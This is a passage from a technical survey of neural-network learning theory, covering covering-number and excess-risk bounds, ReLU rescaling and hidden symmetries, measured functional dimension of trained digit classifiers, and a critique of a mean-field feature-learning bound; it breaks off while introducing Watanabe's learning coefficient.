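Risk is the expected loss on new data, and excess risk is the risk of the trained network minus the lowest risk in its class. Deng and colleagues bound the excess risk of a network that minimises the average loss on n independent examples. Write E(ε) for the entropy bound (S − H) log(C/ε) − log G. For a general loss that is bounded and changes at a limited rate, the expected excess risk is at most

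(k/√n)·(√E(ε₀) + √(S − H))

where k and the radius ε₀ depend on the loss and on B, but not on n. This is called the slow rate.

A faster rate is possible if the losses satisfy the Bernstein condition. It requires that a function whose loss often differs from that of the best function also has a noticeably higher risk. More exactly, the variance of the difference in loss must be at most a constant times the excess risk. The expected excess risk is then of order

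(E(1/(λn)) + 1)/n

where λ is the largest rate at which the loss changes with the prediction.

In the example with 21 dimensions instead of 31, the dimension factor falls by about 18 percent at the slow rate, where it is under a square root, and by 32 percent at the fast rate. But under both guarantees, the number of examples needed to reach a given error is roughly proportional to the dimension, so it falls by about a third.

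The dependence on n does not change. Deng and colleagues prove that no method can improve on 1/√n for the absolute loss or on 1/n for the squared loss, apart from a logarithmic factor in the second case. For the absolute loss, they consider labels drawn like flips of a slightly biased coin, where one outcome has probability either 1/2 + 1/(6√n) or 1/2 − 1/(6√n). Nobody can reliably tell from n examples which probability is correct, and a wrong guess raises the expected loss by an amount of order 1/√n. This argument needs only constant functions, so it does not show whether the bound has to grow with S − H.

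Regression with Gaussian noise settles that point. Suppose the labels are the output of some network in the class plus noise with variance τ², and that the input distribution has a density that is positive almost everywhere on the input region. For any method of estimation, the worst-case expected squared error is then at least about

τ²(S − H)/n

when n is large. Linear regression with p coefficients has an error of about τ²p/n, so S − H plays the part of the number of coefficients. The proof makes this comparison literal. Close to a setting with S − H independent derivatives, fitting the network is almost the same as a linear regression on those derivatives. With τ = 1 and n = 1,000, the limiting formula gives 0.021 for the example, whereas counting all 31 parameters would suggest 0.031.

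The matching upper bound applies to a least-squares fit over the functions in the class that stay between −A and A, where A is at least 1 and the target stays within the same limits. Its expected squared error is at most four times the error of the best function in this restricted class, plus

(72·max(τ, A)²/n)·(E(τ/n) + 6)

For a fixed architecture whose class contains the target, this is of order (S − H) log n / n. It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log n and a large constant.

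That constant matters in practice. In the ten-neuron example with τ = A = 1 and a target in the restricted class, C is 1,920. Two functions between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the squared error is at most 4 even without training. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 21, which makes it useless. It falls below 4 at about 6,000 examples, or about 9,150 if only reordering is taken into account. With 784 inputs, it takes about 4.2 million examples to get below 4, whether or not rescaling is taken into account. Shen acknowledges that bounds which scale with the parameter count can be vacuous for heavily overparameterized networks.

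Statisticians often let the network grow with n so that it can approximate a smooth target more and more closely. The symmetries don't change the rate in this case either, because S and S − H grow at the same speed. For targets with smoothness s and d inputs, Deng and colleagues obtain an error of order

((log³ n)/n)^(2s/(2s + d))

which they present as an illustration and not as a new rate. Ou and Bölcskei gain more here without any symmetry. Their tighter entropy bounds remove a factor of log⁶ n from the best previous result for Lipschitz functions, which are functions with a limited rate of change.

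The covering bound measures the distance between two networks by the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. If two networks agree to within ε everywhere, their losses stay close even when an adversary perturbs the inputs. The slow-rate upper bound therefore also applies to adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst small perturbation of each example. A cover that only compares functions at the training inputs doesn't guarantee this, since two functions can agree at those points and differ nearby. The uniform cover also works for any test distribution on the same region, even one that differs from the training distribution.

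## Measuring the dimension of actual networks

The exponent S − H in the covering bound applies to a whole class of networks. A single network in the class may have fewer than S − H independent ways to change its function, and a computer can estimate how many. The functional dimension of a parameter setting is the number of independent changes to the network's function that small parameter steps can produce. It is defined as the rank of the derivative of the function with respect to the parameters at that setting.

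For a ReLU network, the functional dimension is at most S − H, because a small rescaling is a parameter step that changes nothing. Differentiating (αw, αb, a/α) at α = 1 gives the direction (w, b, −a). A small step in this direction changes the neuron's feature at the rate

a·σ′(z)·(w·x + b) − a·σ(z) = a·(zσ′(z) − σ(z))

where z = w·x + b. For ReLU, σ(z) equals zσ′(z) on both sides of the kink, so the rate is zero for every input. At a typical setting, the H rescalings give H independent directions of this kind, and at most S − H directions are left that can change the function.

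### Estimating the rank from sampled inputs

To estimate the functional dimension, one evaluates the derivative at a finite number of inputs. The result is a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each input (or for each output at each input) and one column for each parameter. For the hinge 3σ(2x − 1) plus an output constant c, four inputs give this matrix:

| Input x | Derivative in w | in b | in a | in c |
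|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The network has S = 4 parameters and H = 1. A step along the rescaling direction, (2, −1, −3, 0), has no effect in any row, and the matrix has rank 3, as expected. If we leave out the first row, the rank falls to 2, because the other three inputs all lie on the sloped side of the kink, where the function is a straight line described by two numbers. More inputs from the same side would not raise the rank.

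A rank computed from sampled inputs is therefore a lower bound on the functional dimension. If the rank equals S − H, that network's functional dimension is exactly S − H, because it cannot be higher. If the rank is smaller, either the network has further redundancy or some of the possible changes to its function do not show up on the sampled inputs.

Because of rounding errors, a parameter direction with no effect on the outputs rarely gives exactly zero on a computer. The usual remedy is to compute the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly the sampled outputs respond to steps in a set of perpendicular parameter directions. The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small threshold.

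The rank only detects continuous redundancy, so reorderings and sign flips do not affect it.

### Nine calibrated networks

Deng and colleagues computed numerical ranks for nine small architectures: three fully connected networks with four inputs, and three convolutional and three residual networks for 8 × 8 pixel images. Each had a single output and non-zero biases. For each architecture and activation, they drew five sets of parameters with different random seeds.

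These networks were untrained. The researchers calibrated the hidden layers on 2S random inputs so that the inputs to the activations spanned their breakpoints, then fixed the parameters and computed the Jacobian at 8S inputs. Calibration avoids the problem in the hinge example, where every input fell on one side of the breakpoint.

The table gives the average ranks for four of the nine architectures. The numbers in brackets are the widths of the hidden layers. For the residual network, the first number is the width of the initial convolution and the others are the inner widths of its blocks.

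| Network | S | S − H | ReLU and leaky ReLU | Hard tanh, both breakpoints | Hard tanh, one breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (16, 16, 8) | 497 | 457 | 457 | 497 | 457 |
| Fully connected (32, 32, 32, 16) | 2,817 | 2,705 | 2,705 | 2,817 | 2,705 |
| Convolutional (8, 12, 16, 8) | 3,869 | 3,825 | 3,825 | 3,869 | 3,848.6 or 3,825 |
| Residual (8; 8, 12, 8) | 4,173 | 4,137 | 4,137 | 4,173 | 4,168.4 or 4,137 |

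With ReLU and leaky ReLU, the rank was exactly S − H for all nine architectures and all five seeds. The results for residual networks confirmed the rule that the output channels of a block with a shortcut do not count towards H. With hard tanh, whose two breakpoints fix a scale, the rank was S in every run where the inputs crossed both breakpoints. When the inputs crossed only the breakpoint at 1, the rank of the fully connected networks was again S − H.

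The convolutional and residual networks have two values in the last column because the result depends on padding, the values a convolution assumes beyond the edge of the image. With one breakpoint in use, a hard tanh channel can be rescaled about the value 1, and the next layer's bias compensates for the shift. With zero padding, filters at the edge receive some zeros that aren't rescaled. The edge then needs a different bias from the interior, but each channel has only one. Padding with 1 removes the mismatch, and the rank fell to S − H in every architecture.

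These results are strong evidence that rescaling is the only continuous redundancy at the calibrated settings. They provide little evidence about how often training reaches such settings, because the calibration was designed to avoid neurons that never switch.

### Hidden symmetries in random networks

A hidden symmetry is a redundancy at a parameter setting that neither reordering neurons nor positive rescaling explains. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated the functional dimension of fully connected networks at random initialisation, without calibration. Their experiments suggest that a network's probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as the width and the number of inputs increase together.

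One source of hidden symmetries is a neuron that is off for every input. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer is always off if all its incoming weights and its bias are negative. None of its parameters then affects the network's output, and small changes to them leave the neuron off.

A second way needs only two neurons in consecutive layers that are never on at the same time. Take the first-layer neurons σ(x − 1) and σ(−x), and the second-layer neuron

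σ(σ(−x) − σ(x − 1) − 1)

which is on only for x below −1. The neuron σ(x − 1) is on only for x above 1. The weight of −1 between them therefore does nothing, and changing it to −0.9 or −2 leaves the function the same. This removes one dimension even though both neurons are active.

Redundancy can also come from a whole layer. A later layer can flatten kinks that earlier layers produced, which makes the parameters behind those kinks irrelevant. The outputs of a layer may also all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, in which case the next layer's weights can change in directions perpendicular to that subspace without affecting the network's output.

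Permanently off neurons help to explain both trends. If the inputs are unrestricted, a first-layer neuron with non-zero incoming weights is on for some inputs, but each further layer adds neurons that may never be on. Greater width makes such neurons less likely, because a neuron with many random incoming weights is very unlikely to have only negative ones.

Random networks therefore need not reach S − H. Grigsby and colleagues note that every architecture with a hidden layer has hidden symmetries on a set of positive volume. This does not contradict the covering exponent, which depends on the largest functional dimension in the class, not a typical one.

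### When the maximum is attained

Several groups identified architectures that have parameter settings reaching S − H. In 2020, Rolnick and Kording gave a geometric condition for recovering a ReLU network's parameters from its function, up to reordering and rescaling. The same year, Phuong and Lampert proved that parameters without hidden symmetries exist if no layer is wider than the one before. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. Neither proof covered, for example, a network with three inputs followed by hidden layers of four, two and three neurons.

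Grillo and Montúfar closed this gap in May 2026 with their theorem for all fully connected architectures with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer. (They use "functional dimension" for the maximum over all settings, so for them it is a property of the architecture.)

Like the 2020 work, their proof uses the boundaries where neurons switch on and off, which appear as kinks in the network's function. In the first layer, each boundary is a line or hyperplane in the input space. A boundary from a later layer bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer, because the earlier neuron's switching changes the slope of the later neuron's input. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends therefore belongs to the later neuron. If every boundary crosses all the boundaries of the adjacent layers, and no later layer hides the kinks, the weights can be worked out layer by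 layer.

Grillo and Montúfar construct such a network by making each layer's boundaries almost parallel within a chosen input region and having the next layer's boundaries cross all of them. They also keep at least one neuron per layer on at every input in the region, so that information about earlier kinks reaches later layers. This requires two neurons, one on where the other is off. Small changes to the weights preserve all these properties, so there is an open region of suitable weights.

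The construction fails if a layer has only one neuron. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, so boundaries in later layers cannot cross in the required way. It is not yet known whether all such architectures reach S − H.

Grillo and Montúfar found open regions with extra redundancy but no removable neuron. The extra redundancy comes from two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer, which can be mixed by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. These matrices have four dimensions, and two of them are ordinary rescalings, so Grillo and Montúfar put the additional loss of dimension at two.

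The additional loss is four, not two, because the output biases can also compensate for a change in either neuron's bias. This agrees with the formula of Gegenfurtner and colleagues for always-on neurons. The correction affects the proof that no neuron can be removed, which shows only that removing a neuron lowers the dimension by at least three, enough to exceed two but not four. The proof still works when every removal lowers the dimension by at least five, as it does if there are at least three inputs, three neurons in each hidden layer and two outputs.

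These results show that both kinds of region exist, but not how large they are. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable settings as an open question, so where training ends up has to be measured.

### Trained digit classifiers

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured redundancy in classifiers trained on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST, each compressed to 256 numbers. They compared the redundancy from rescaling with all other redundancy in networks with three hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and ten outputs, so S = 25,418 and H = 192.

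They took three such networks, trained from different seeds, at the first checkpoint after the training error had fallen to 0.1 percent. They computed the Jacobian on a fixed set of 10,000 training images and counted the independent parameter directions that had no first-order effect on any output. They treated a singular value as zero if it was less than a billionth of the largest.

| Network | Directions with no effect | From rescaling | Constructed by layer | Explained by neither |
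|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 3,221 | 192 | 3,036 | 18 |
| Seed 1 | 3,283 | 192 | 3,102 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 3,824 | 192 | 3,621 | 47 |

Rescaling explains only 5 to 6 percent of the directions with no effect. These directions make up 13 to 15 percent of the parameter dimensions, and rescaling removes 0.8 percent. The count is not very sensitive to the threshold. For seed 0, where the boundary between zero and non-zero singular values was least clear, a threshold a thousand times stricter changed the count from 3,221 to 3,220.

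The missing rank comes from the parameter values that training reached, together with the kind of images used. A shortage of images can't explain it either, because with ten outputs per image, the Jacobian has 100,000 rows, about four times as many as it has columns.

The "constructed" column counts directions that Lanzillotta and Hofmann found by looking for changes within each layer and then checking that changes in different layers can be combined. It overlaps slightly with the rescaling column, so the two counts do not simply add up. Moving in a straight line along these directions leaves the outputs on the 10,000 images exactly the same until a neuron switches on or off for one of those images. Rescaling orbits, by contrast, are generally curved.

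Most of this freedom seems to come from neurons that are on for only some images. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 64 incoming weights and a bias. If it is on for only 40 images, keeping its values on those images fixed imposes at most 40 conditions on its 65 parameters, so at least 25 directions are free. It is off for all other images, and a small enough change leaves it off. If a neuron is off for every image, all its parameters are free. In larger networks with 128 neurons per layer, between 75 and 86 neurons in the last hidden layer were off for all 10,000 images after 500 passes through the training data.

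Other activations fit this explanation. A leaky ReLU neuron passes some signal on both sides of its kink, so it is never completely off. The one leaky ReLU network in the comparison had the same 192 rescaling directions but only 1,211 directions with no effect. GELU networks had many directions with very small effects, but no clearly separated set with exactly zero effect.

The redundancy also grows during training. In one of the networks with 128 neurons per layer, the second hidden layer has 16,512 parameters. With the other layers held fixed, this layer had 2,691 free directions when the training error reached 0.1 percent and 9,583 after 500 passes. The number of rescalings stayed the same because it depends only on the architecture.

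Size affected trained networks in almost the opposite way from random ones. After 500 passes, the free share of the second layer's parameters rose from 6.7 percent at width 32 to 87.9 percent at width 256. At width 128, it fell from 79.9 percent with two hidden layers to zero with five. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because Grigsby and colleagues asked whether a random network has any hidden symmetry, while Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how much of one layer is redundant on digit images after training. But the difference makes results for random networks a poor guide to trained ones.

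### All inputs or only the sampled ones

Unlike rescaling, which preserves the output on every possible input, the other free directions in the trained networks preserve it on 10,000 particular images. They may not be hidden symmetries, which must hold on all inputs, because a new image could switch on a neuron that was off for all 10,000. In the hinge example, the extra free direction disappeared when an input from the other side of the kink was added.

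Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested how much their results depend on the sample by adding 10,000 new inputs and recomputing the free directions for each layer separately. They used the networks with 128 neurons per layer after 500 passes, not the smaller ones in the table.

- With new digit images, 93.8 to 99.0 percent of the free directions in the hidden layers remained.
- With photographs of house numbers, 96.7 to 99.4 percent remained.
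- With pure noise, an average of 99.9 percent remained in the second hidden layer and 98.9 percent in the third.

Most of the redundancy is therefore not specific to the original 10,000 images. But the tests cover only a small part of the 256-dimensional input space, and inputs chosen to activate inactive neurons might remove more of the redundancy.

Free directions also have a limited range. The Jacobian describes infinitesimal steps, and a longer step may switch neurons on or off. Lanzillotta and Hofmann moved the parameters along randomly chosen directions from the constructed set. For every ReLU network of this type that they tested, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of directions changed the outputs by no more than 0.001 at the distances checked, up to 0.316. This range was at least 100 times as long as the range for random directions in the whole parameter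 space. By contrast, moving any distance along a rescaling orbit leaves the output unchanged.

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) derives conditions under which a deep ReLU network's outputs on finitely many inputs determine its parameters locally, up to rescaling. The method replaces the weights with quantities that rescaling doesn't change. Near a given parameter setting, the outputs depend linearly on these quantities. The trained digit classifiers cannot satisfy such conditions on the 10,000 images, because thousands of small parameter changes other than rescaling leave all the outputs the same.

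This extra redundancy does not lower the exponent S − H, because the covering bound compares functions on all inputs and covers the whole class, not only the settings that training reaches. A bound that compares functions only on n sampled inputs could be smaller when n is less than S − H, because the Jacobian of a one-output network on those inputs has rank at most n. Deng and colleagues leave this sample-based version of their bound for future work.

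## A feature-learning bound that counts dimensions per neuron

The covering bounds of Deng and colleagues apply to the best-fitting network in a class but don't explain how training finds it. Xodarev gives an error bound for one training method, noisy gradient descent on a very wide two-layer network. The bound grows with the number of effective dimensions per neuron, so ReLU's rescaling symmetry lowers it but tanh's sign flip does not. However, the proof has gaps, and some can't be closed without changing the result.

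### A network as a distribution over neurons

The network in this setting averages the features of its m neurons, so its output depends only on the fraction of neurons with each parameter setting. If a third of the neurons have one setting and the rest have another, the network computes the same function with three neurons as with three million. A probability distribution μ over the (d + 2)-dimensional space of single-neuron parameters therefore describes the network completely, and the output is the average feature under μ. For an infinitely wide network, μ can be spread over infinitely many points.

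This is the mean-field view. The name comes from physics, where it describes particles that respond only to the average effect of all the others. Here, the gradient for one neuron depends on the other neurons only through the network's output.

In noisy gradient descent, each step moves every neuron slightly downhill on the loss and adds a small random kick. A temperature λ sets the size of the kicks. There is also a pull towards a fixed reference distribution π, which amounts to weight decay if π is Gaussian. As m grows, the kicks average out across the neurons and the distribution follows a predictable path. After long training it settles at the distribution that minimises

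expected loss + λ·KL(μ‖π)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far μ is from π. The divergence is infinite for any distribution that sits on finitely many points, so the noise always keeps the neurons spread out.

For ReLU, the neurons spread along the orbits. The loss depends on a neuron only through its feature, so the loss is constant along an orbit, and the density of neurons there varies only with π. If π is Gaussian, the density on each orbit is highest where the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length.

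Xodarev sets the initial weights and learning rates by the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), a scaling rule that lets neurons move noticeably during training even as the width grows. Under some other scalings, a very wide network can fit the data while its neurons barely move, so it learns no features.

### Four sources of error

The bound on the expected squared error has four main terms, each with a constant in front:

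- a statistical term, K(d_eff + 2 − D_orb)(log n)²/n, for learning from n examples
- an optimization term, e^(−αT), for stopping after a training time T, where the rate α depends on λ
- a width term, 1/m, for using m neurons instead of infinitely many
- a sparse term, for the part of the target that K features leave out, plus a multiple of λK

K, written S* in the paper, is the number of distinct active features. Xodarev expands the target in a series of standard functions, drops every coefficient below a multiple of λ, and defines K as the smallest number of features that can produce the rest. A linear target needs two ReLU features that point in opposite directions. A piecewise-linear function of one direction with k kinks needs at most k + 2. K grows only like log(1/λ) for tanh features and a smooth target that varies along one direction and has exponentially decaying coefficients.

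The effective input dimension d_eff is the number of input directions on which the target depends. The 2 accounts for the bias and the outgoing weight, and D_orb is the orbit dimension. A ReLU feature therefore has the factor d + 1 if the target depends on all d inputs, r + 1 if it depends on r directions, and 2 if it depends on one. A tanh feature of one direction has the factor 3, one each for its midpoint, steepness and height.

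### Five features and ten thousand examples

With n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and (log n)²/n is 0.0085. The table gives the statistical term for K = 5 and 100 inputs, without its constant. The last column is for bounded activations such as tanh, for which Xodarev proves a version of the term with one logarithm instead of two.

| Activation | Directions in the target | Factor | Two logarithms | One logarithm |
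|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | 101 | 4.28 | 0.465 |
| tanh | 100 | 102 | 4.33 | 0.470 |
| ReLU | 1 | 2 | 0.085 | 0.009 |
| tanh | 1 | 3 | 0.127 | 0.014 |

A ReLU feature of one direction has fewer dimensions than a tanh feature, so its term would be one third smaller if both terms had the same number of logarithms. But ReLU is unbounded, which adds a factor of log n. Its term is therefore (2/3)·log n times the tanh term, which makes it larger when there are at least five examples. Here the terms are 0.085 for ReLU and 0.014 for tanh, so the ReLU bound is about six times larger.

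The second logarithm comes from the method of proof. For an unbounded activation, Xodarev cuts off the parameters at a radius proportional to √(log n). Squared errors inside the cut-off can still grow with log n, which produces the extra factor. By the paper's calculation, the cut-off adds only a multiple of log log n to the logarithm in the metric entropy. Deng and colleagues bound the inputs and parameters from the start, so they need only one logarithm for ReLU.

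The comparison also uses the same K for both activations, which is artificial, though it favours neither. A target with a few kinks needs few ReLU features but many tanh features, and a smooth target can reverse this. This difference in K can easily matter more than the difference between 2 and 3 dimensions per neuron.

The other terms can be much smaller. Suppose m = n, λ = 1/n and T = (log n)²/α. Then, again ignoring constants, the width term is 0.0001, the optimization term is about 10⁻³⁷, and the λK part of the sparse term is 0.0005. Making the optimization term this small may take a lot of computation, however, because α can be extremely small at low temperature, which makes T enormous.

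### An identifiability theorem without a rescalable activation

Xodarev uses an identifiability theorem to support subtracting D_orb. By this theorem, two distributions give the same function exactly when merging each orbit into a point, and all neurons with zero outgoing weight into another point, makes the distributions equal.

The theorem assumes that the activation is real-analytic and not a polynomial. This excludes ReLU, which has a kink. An appendix mentions this exclusion and refers to a separate argument based on the regions between hinges, but does not carry out that argument.

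D_orb is zero for every activation that the theorem covers, because the hypotheses exclude every activation for which a neuron loses a dimension. By the earlier classification, a neuron loses a dimension only if its activation is an exponential or a power on each side of a centre. A power that is analytic at its centre is a polynomial, and the theorem excludes polynomials. The exponential is analytic, but the paper also requires activations to have a bounded slope, and an exponential's slope is unbounded.

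A second theorem, which describes the symmetry group for several activations, contradicts itself. Under part (b), tanh has a sign-flip symmetry, but under part (d), real-analytic, non-polynomial activations, which include tanh, have no symmetry at typical active neurons. The proof of part (d) wrongly assumes that an activation with a symmetry z → λz + μ must be a polynomial. Tanh, with z → −z, and sine, with z → z + π, are counterexamples. Part (d) is easy to fix by claiming only that these activations have no continuous symmetry, since they may have discrete ones. D_orb stays at zero, so the error bound does not change.

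### Equal functions from different distributions

The identifiability theorem has a more serious problem, even for tanh. If half of the neurons are at (w, b, a) and the other half are at (w, b, −a), their features cancel and the network computes zero. It also computes zero for other choices of w, b and a that no sign flip relates to the first.

Splitting a neuron gives a second counterexample. If all neurons are at (w, b, 2), the average feature is 2σ(w·x + b). Putting half of them at (w, b, 1) and half at (w, b, 3) gives the same function. More generally, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* that the function depends only on the average outgoing weight for each value of the incoming weights, so many distributions give the same network.

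Fixing every outgoing weight at 1 would remove both examples, but not a third one. Take one input and neurons with w = 2 and a = 1, and draw their biases from the density 1/(π cosh b). Their average feature is

∫ tanh(2x + b)/(π cosh b) db = tanh(x)

so a spread of steep neurons computes exactly the same function as a single neuron with half the slope. This is a direct calculation with Fourier transforms, not a published result.

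The proof fails at the step from equal averages to equal distributions. If two distributions give the same function, any linear measurement of a feature has the same average under both. Xodarev then uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which sums and products of such measurements can approximate every continuous function of the parameters on a bounded region. But equal averages of the measurements do not imply equal averages of their products. In the splitting example, the average outgoing weight is 2 in both networks, but the average of its square is 4 in one and 5 in the other.

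The theorem applies only to a class of distributions, which could in principle exclude such examples. Inequivalent distributions in this class must differ in the average of some power of the measurements, up to a power M. If M is at least 2, the class includes both split networks because their average squares differ, so the theorem is false. If M = 1, the definition requires the average feature to distinguish inequivalent distributions, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

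Two distributions over neurons do agree up to single-neuron symmetries if they produce the same distribution of features. This is a weaker statement because the network's function is only the mean of that distribution, and a mean does not determine a distribution. Sussmann's theorem avoids the problem because it compares finite networks from which no neuron can be removed.

### A density does not become a set of points

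The statistical term counts dimensions for K features, but noisy training produces a continuous spread of neurons. To connect the two, Xodarev states that after long training and merging each orbit, the active neurons lie on a bounded number of points.

This cannot be true at any positive temperature. Each point of the quotient corresponds to an orbit, and the orbits of tanh and ReLU neurons have zero volume in the space of single-neuron parameters. The long-run distribution has a density, so every orbit has zero probability, and so does every point of the quotient.

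Xodarev discusses the conflict and describes the full distribution as a set of smooth ridges, one around each active orbit, with a width of about √λ. On this reading, the finite set contains only the centres of the ridges. If the ridges are narrow, a network with K neurons might be a good approximation, but that would need a proof that the approximation adds little error. The statistical term also comes from a bound for fitting networks with K features, and the trained network is not such a network.

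The steep tanh neurons show that narrow ridges need not form. Suppose the target is tanh(x), with one Gaussian input. For every slope w above 1, some density of biases b makes neurons with that slope average to tanh(x). If w is drawn uniformly between 2 and 3, b from the matching density, and a uniformly between 0 and 2, the resulting distribution fits the target exactly and has a finite divergence Q from a Gaussian π.

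No distribution has a lower expected loss than this one. The long-run distribution minimises the loss plus λ times the divergence, so its divergence cannot exceed Q, however small λ is. If the neurons gathered in a few ever narrower ridges, the divergence would grow without limit, so they must stay spread out even as the temperature goes to zero. One tanh neuron would be enough for this target, but noisy training leads to a wide spread of neurons that computes the same function.

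### Finding the relevant directions

In the table, replacing 100 directions with one lowers the ReLU term from 4.28 to 0.085. This saving is far larger than any from the symmetries, but it has the weakest support.

A cover must include every network that training might produce, not only the target. This is a problem for Xodarev's argument that if the target depends on x only through k linear combinations, one can build the cover in those k coordinates. Training starts without information about the k directions. Random kicks also push the incoming weights in all d directions, so the learned features generally depend on irrelevant inputs too.

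The formula can be far off. Suppose the inputs are 100,000 independent Gaussian variables and the target is v·x, where v is an unknown vector of length 1. The target depends on one direction and needs two ReLU features, so for 10,000 examples the statistical term, without its constant, is 2 × 2 × 0.0085 = 0.034. But 10,000 examples can determine v in at most 10,000 of its 100,000 dimensions. If v points in a random direction, on average 90 percent of its squared length lies in the other dimensions, about which the data give no information. The expected squared error of any method is therefore at least 0.9.

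The constant in front of the term may depend on the input distribution, and therefore on d. If the constant grew with d, the bound would hold, but it would no longer show that the sample size depends on d_eff instead of d. The example contradicts Xodarev's claim that no additional covering term depends on the full input dimension.

A corrected count has to include the numbers that specify the directions, and choosing k directions out of d takes k(d − k) of them. Suppose that five features all depend on the same unknown direction among 100 inputs. The direction takes 99 numbers. Given the direction, five ReLU features take 10 more and five tanh features take 15, so the totals are 109 and 114, far fewer than the 505 and 510 for unrestricted features. Counting the direction shrinks ReLU's advantage over tanh from a third to about 4 percent. These totals apply only if training makes all five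 features share a direction.

Xodarev presents the effective input dimension as in line with Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, but their effective dimension is a different quantity that depends on how the inputs are spread as well as on the target. They study targets that depend on k unknown directions, with k much smaller than d, and note that such a target has about kd parameters to estimate. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, even the best method needs about d examples. Their effective dimension falls well below d only when the inputs themselves have low-dimensional structure.

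With this definition, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with the effective dimension. In earlier analyses of gradient training, it grew as a power of d, with an exponent that depends on the target and can be large. But the computing time may grow exponentially with the effective dimension in the worst case. They describe conditions under which training takes only polynomial time, for instance when the weights are confined to a sphere.

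### What mean-field training can establish

Part of the argument still holds without the identifiability theorem. An upper bound on a covering number needs only one representative per orbit, so the count K(d + 1) is correct, apart from an output constant, for a class of networks with K ReLU neurons and all d inputs. The argument still lacks a proof that a wide network behaves like one with K neurons after noisy training.

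Shang and colleagues prove such a result in a more restricted setting. Their neurons have incoming weights of unit length, no biases, and outgoing weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a weighted average of M features with the same activation and unknown directions. Fixing the length of the incoming weights rules out the steep tanh neurons of the earlier example.

In this setting, the long-run distribution still has a density, but it concentrates in spikes around the M hidden directions when λ is small compared with 1/d. The share of neurons near each direction approaches that feature's weight in the target. The guarantee is loose at moderate temperatures. Even with unlimited data and λd = 0.0001, it allows 13 percent of the neurons to lie more than 0.5 away from every hidden direction, before any constants are included. The analysis also concerns the limit of very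 long training, with training times that grow exponentially with the number of examples.

For a target with a single hidden direction w*, the spikes' location depends on the activation function. Shang and colleagues expand this function in Hermite polynomials, which are alternately odd and even. If the first non-constant term is odd, the neurons gather near w*. If it is even, the theorem guarantees only that they gather near w* or −w*, and the natural space is a sphere with opposite points merged. This sign-flip quotient has the same dimension as the sphere.

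The dimension count comes from a first-order expansion. When a neuron's weights w are close to a hidden direction w_j, its feature is approximately

σ(w_j·x) + σ′(w_j·x)·((w − w_j)·x)

Averaging over a spike gives a multiple of σ(w_j·x) plus a term σ′(w_j·x)(u·x) for some vector u. The multiple is set by one number and u by d numbers, so M spikes span at most M(d + 1) dimensions, even though the distribution is infinitely complex. From this, Shang and colleagues obtain an expected squared error of order d/n for one hidden direction and Md/n for several, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the full input dimension d even when the target depends on only one direction.

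Both papers use activations without a rescaling symmetry. Shang and colleagues require the activation and its first three derivatives to be bounded. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth, bounded approximation and fix the outgoing weights at 1 and −1.

The expansion does suggest that for ReLU, each spike would span d dimensions instead of d + 1. Since ReLU(z) = z·σ′(z), the function σ(w_j·x) already has the form σ′(w_j·x)(u·x), with u = w_j. The saved dimension corresponds to the rescaling symmetry. A proof would have to deal with the kink, which raises the expansion's typical error from order δ² to order δ^1.5 for weights at a small distance δ from w_j.

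## Zero and duplicate neurons, where more dimensions are lost

The dimension counts so far apply to networks in which every neuron affects the output and no two neurons duplicate each other. A network loses more dimensions when either condition fails.

A typical tanh neuron with ten inputs has 12 effective dimensions. If its outgoing weight a is zero, the function changes only when a changes, so 11 of the 12 dimensions are lost.

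Two neurons with the same w and b, and so the same z = w·x + b, affect the output only through the sum of their outgoing weights, a₁ + a₂. The pair has 24 parameters, but small steps can change the function in only 12 independent ways. One of the 12 lost directions shifts weight from a₁ to a₂, which preserves the function exactly. The other 11 pull the two neurons apart. Suppose we add a₂v to the first neuron's z and subtract a₁v from the second's, where v is a small linear function of x plus a constant. The first-order effects cancel, and the output changes by about

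½a₁a₂(a₁ + a₂)σ″(z)v²

Halving the step therefore cuts the effect to a quarter. These directions are nearly free for short steps, but not for long ones.

Duplicates can also cancel completely. Theiss and colleagues use the term "zero group" for neurons with the same w and b whose outgoing weights add up to zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the output, so w and b can take any values as long as all its neurons still share them. ReLU neurons can be duplicates without having equal weights. For example, 3σ(2x − 1) and σ(4x − 2) are hinges with the same kink and direction, so their sum is a single hinge of slope 10.

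### The learning coefficient

The rank of the derivative counts the 11 separating directions as completely free, although longer steps along them change the function. A better measure for such cases is the learning coefficient λ, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in a theory of Bayesian learning for models with redundant parameters.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, let K(θ) be half the mean squared difference between the network with parameters θ and the target function. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings with K below ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like

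ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

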